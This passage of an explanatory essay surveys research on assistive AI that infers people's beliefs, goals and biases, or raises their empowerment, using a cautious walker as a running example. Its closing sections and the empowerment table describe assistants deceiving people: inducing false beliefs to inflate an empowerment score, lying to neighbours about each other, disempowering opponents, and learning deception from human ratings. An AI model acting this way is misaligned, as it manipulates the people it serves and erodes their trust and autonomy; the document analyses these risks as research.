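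It would help to include her estimate of the danger in θ, which represents what the robot doesn't know, but θ stays fixed throughout the game, and her estimate should fall after every safe trip. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a different kind of learning, in which people find out what they like by trying things. The robot sees what they choose but not how much they enjoy it. People who choose better on their own aren't always easier to help, because the robot's help depends on how much their choices reveal about what they like. For example, the robot can easily infer the tastes of someone who goes back to a café only after a good meal, even if a more adventurous diner would eat better without help.

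## Is estimating the internal model the right first step?

Reddy and colleagues' assistant estimates what a person believes, then what they want, and only then helps. The best arguments for this order are that the assistant can't interpret what someone does without knowing what they expected to happen, and that what it learns about their beliefs in one task carries over to others. But the first step takes a lot of work, and other researchers start with something else.

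| Starting point | What the assistant does for the frightened walker | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate her beliefs | Tells her that the rock is dry | Errands on which it already knows her goal |
| Predict her actions | Gets the cart ready to go inland | Many records of people in similar situations |
| Widen her options | Keeps both paths clear | A measure of how much her actions affect what happens |
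| Learn her biases and goals together | Works out that she is cautious and wants to reach the village | Many tasks that she plans in the same way |

### Predicting people directly

Every explicit model of a person is wrong somewhere. A program that learns from data to predict what people do might capture habits of theirs that no designer thought of, and for many kinds of help a good prediction is enough.

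*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared three approaches in a driving simulator. A robot car with slow trucks ahead and a human driver behind does best by merging in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. One version of the robot modeled the driver as having goals, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learned how much each mattered. Another trained a neural network to predict the driver's movements without assuming any goals. A third learned by trial and error, without predicting the driver.

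The version that assumed the driver had goals did best and needed the least data. With the neural network, the robot let the driver pass, and more practice didn't help because the robot never merged and so never saw a driver make room. It matched the first version only when the researchers gave it examples of the best strategy, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. Trial and error took far more data than that and never performed nearly as well.

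An assistant could get stuck with the walker in the same way. If it predicts that she will go inland and never mentions the rock, it won't find out what she would do if she knew the rock was dry.

Swamy and colleagues also changed the simulated driver so that the robot's assumptions were wrong. For example, some drivers had blind spots and didn't know the robot was there. The network caught up with the goal-based robot in most of these tests but didn't outperform it, partly because the goal-based robot was lucky. It wrongly expected aggressive drivers to brake, so it merged, and merging happened to work out well in the long run. The researchers expect prediction to do better eventually if it has enough of the right data. They didn't test real people, and their goal-based robot assumed that drivers knew its plans, so the study supports modelling people's goals more than modelling their beliefs.

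### Assistance on a larger scale

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft without showing it the plans. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals. They needed a simulated builder to train the assistant, so they recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight ways of imitating them. The table shows the best version of each type. Lower prediction errors are better.

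| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copies the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copies people and also plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The builders that combined copying with planning also produced the best assistants. Most of the description of people came from data, but the most useful model still included a goal.

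The assistant predicts which block belongs in each place and what the builder will do next, then searches through possible futures for a helpful action. In simulation, it saved the builder about 65 of 245 actions. An assistant that only predicted the builder's next action, much as autocomplete does, saved about five. Sixteen people rated the goal-predicting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

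Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the builder acts on the true state of the blocks and the true goal. That was reasonable in their study because participants practiced first and could see the plan overlaid on the game, so they had little opportunity to be wrong. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them. If the person had misread the plan, the assistant would have repeated their mistake throughout the house. The study is good evidence that goal inference works on a large scale, but it doesn't show that an assistant can ignore a person's beliefs.

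Language models learn mainly by predicting text, yet the best ones now answer more than 90% of simple questions about false beliefs correctly, so designers may not need to build an explicit model of beliefs by hand. But an assistant also has to take a person's beliefs into account when it interprets their request, and models that answer false-belief questions correctly don't always do this.

### Widening what a person can do

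Another approach avoids inferring goals altogether. The assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is how much their actions influence what happens later. If a is what the person does now and s⁺ is the state at some later time, a standard measure is

I(a; s⁺) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺|a) / P(s⁺)].

Suppose someone faces two doors to different rooms. If they use both equally often, their choice of door gives one bit of information about where they will be. If one door is locked, they end up in the same room whichever door they try, so their choice gives zero bits. An assistant can therefore help by unlocking the door, even if it doesn't know which room they want.

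Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add this quantity up over time, with later moments counting for less. The original measure of empowerment uses the most influence a person could have. Theirs, called effective empowerment, uses the influence they have given how they really behave. They proved that, over a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

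so people with high effective empowerment must also be doing well on average. The proof assumes softmax choice, that every state is reachable, and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
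| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in every kitchen. But the reward-inference assistant was about as good as random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third, so beating it is weak evidence of how empowerment would compare with a competent method of inferring goals.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a later version with real people in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to complete text only while a language model was confident about what the programmer would type next, so that it handles the routine parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make. Of 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a length limit. The programmers accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with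 6.18% of the other assistant's. It also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may be much of why people preferred it. This kind of assistant can also complete a programmer's mistakes, because some mistakes are predictable. If a programmer wrongly thinks a list is already sorted, the obvious next line may contain the same error, and the assistant will complete it.

### Options a person doesn't know about

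An unlocked door is no use to someone who thinks it is locked, but the original measure of empowerment still counts it. Effective empowerment leaves it out because the person never uses it. This creates a different problem for the walker. Suppose we measure only how much her choice at the fork affects which path she is on a few minutes later.

| Her estimate of the chance of falling | How often she takes the cliff path | Effective empowerment |
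|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25% | 0.025 bits |
| 0.04 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0 (the truth) | 98% | 0.13 bits |

Telling her the truth raises the score, but misleading her into thinking the chance is 0.04 raises it much further, because she then can't decide between the paths. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it averages over many possible goals and she has only one.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids rewarding indecision. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate the chance C that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. With their preferred settings, the person's power is

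log₂ Σ C(g)².

Ignoring the discount, if the walker could reliably reach either of two villages, her power would be 1 bit. If she didn't know the road to the second village and would find it only 10% of the time, her power would be log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits. Telling her about the road would raise her power to 1 bit.

This measure also discourages an assistant from offering too many choices. Suppose people choose by softmax with β = 2, and the option they want is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. By this measure, the best menu has about six options, and people pick the one they want about 60% of the time. With 20 options, that falls to 28%.

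To calculate C, however, the assistant must predict what the walker would do if she wanted to reach the second village, which depends on whether she knows the road. With the improved measure, the assistant can therefore skip the second step of Reddy and colleagues' order, but it must still do the first, which is to estimate her internal model. Heitzig and Potham support the measure with mathematical arguments and small examples, but haven't yet tested it with people.

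People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. Helping one person can also limit someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that moved boxes to increase a user's empowerment. This reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions.

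### Learning biases and goals together

False beliefs are only one source of mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues wanted to learn a person's biases from data instead of guessing them.

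One method trains a neural network to plan as the person does, turning a map and a reward into a policy. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour. Because any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, the method assumes that the person plans similar tasks in the same way. It also requires either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person plans nearly optimally.

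The tests used simulated people in small mazes. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward.

| Simulated person | Assume softmax choice | Learn biases from tasks with known rewards | Learn biases, starting from near-optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 77% | 99% | 76% |
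| Underestimates the risk of slipping | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Overestimates the risk of slipping | 91% | 91% | 92% |

The last three rows are for people who also choose somewhat randomly. Learning a person's biases helped on average, but it made little difference for the last type, which most resembles the walker. The network also planned imperfectly. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

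The inferred reward earned only 2.6% when the network neither started near optimal planning nor received any known rewards. Yet for the person who planned perfectly, this version predicted 72% of actions in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal planning. An assistant can therefore get better at predicting a person's actions while learning almost nothing about what they want.

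The version with known rewards starts much as Reddy and colleagues do, by learning what mistakes someone makes on tasks where their goal is clear. It can represent more kinds of mistake, but what it learns is harder to use. An assistant that knows she thinks the rock is slippery can work out what to say to her, but it can't do that from a network that only reproduces her caution.

### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

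The walker puts the chance of falling at 0.10. If the assistant thinks she puts it at 0.08, it will attribute the rest of her avoidance to a dislike of edges worth 2, but it will still correctly predict that she would take the cliff path if she knew the rock was dry. If it thinks she puts it at 0.05, it will infer a dislike worth 5 and wrongly predict that she would go inland anyway. Any estimate above 0.06 gives the right prediction for this choice, so a rough estimate may be good enough.

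Small errors can sometimes be harmful. In the contrived cases that Hong and colleagues constructed, a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as any number between 0 and 1. The person is especially likely to choose exactly the actions in the data, but no more likely than expected to choose actions right next to them. An assistant that misses these spikes in probability will predict the person well for almost every action and still infer a completely wrong reward.

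For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues proved that the average error in predicted behaviour, measured by KL, is at most

2|A|·R_max/(1 − γ)² × Δ,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the size of the largest reward and Δ is the largest total error in the person's believed next-state probabilities. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.2, the bound is 80. For comparison, an assistant that expects the walker to go inland 2% of the time, when she almost always does, has an error of about 4. The bound shows that better estimates of belief improve the guarantee, but it is far too loose to show that a particular assistant is safe.

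Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of people's real behaviour into its model, its guesses steadily improved. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers assumed the data could identify it. The assistant can't distinguish the walker's fear from a dislike of edges by observing her behaviour, however accurately it predicts what she does.

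Knowing about someone's mistake can even make their goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person stands near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can then infer their preference.

### Privacy and influence

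To estimate what people believe, an assistant has to watch them closely. Kolb's household robot tracks which way people are facing, and it would have to track visitors too in order to estimate what they had seen. The estimates can be more sensitive than the observations they are based on. Zhu's filter used about a hundred actions to infer how quickly simulated users forgot things. If something similar worked on real people, a household robot might detect that someone's memory was failing before they had told anyone, and an insurer might want that information.

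Predicting people directly doesn't avoid this problem, because it also requires records of what they do. Heitzig and Potham's measure needs somewhat less personal information, since it uses goals that people in general might have instead of one person's own. An assistant that estimates beliefs could also store less. For example, it could delete its estimate of where a woman thinks her keys are once she has found them. There would need to be a much better reason to store an estimate of how good her memory is.

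An accurate estimate of someone's beliefs also shows how to influence them. Suppose the owner of a café on the inland path learns that the walker puts the danger at 0.10 and that a few safe trips along the cliff would change her mind. He can keep her on the inland path without making her more afraid if he discourages her from trying the cliff, perhaps by mentioning an old accident whenever she seems tempted.

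An assistant might mislead people even when its designers want it to help them. Heitzig and Potham warn that their assistant could give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people achieve more. For example, if two neighbours would each repair a path only if the other did, it could tell each that the other had already agreed. They suggest penalising the assistant for any gap between what people believe about each other and what it expects them to do. This penalty would discourage the lie to the neighbours, but not a lie about the rock. Deliberate misuse is even simpler. Myers and colleagues note that reversing one sign in their objective would produce an assistant that reduces a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

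Leaving out an explicit model of beliefs wouldn't remove these dangers. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people who rate an AI's answers can be fooled, so training on their ratings can reward deception. An AI trained this way could learn which false impressions raise its ratings without keeping a record of them that people could read. If the assistant has written down that the walker thinks the rock is slippery, she can at least read and correct the entry.
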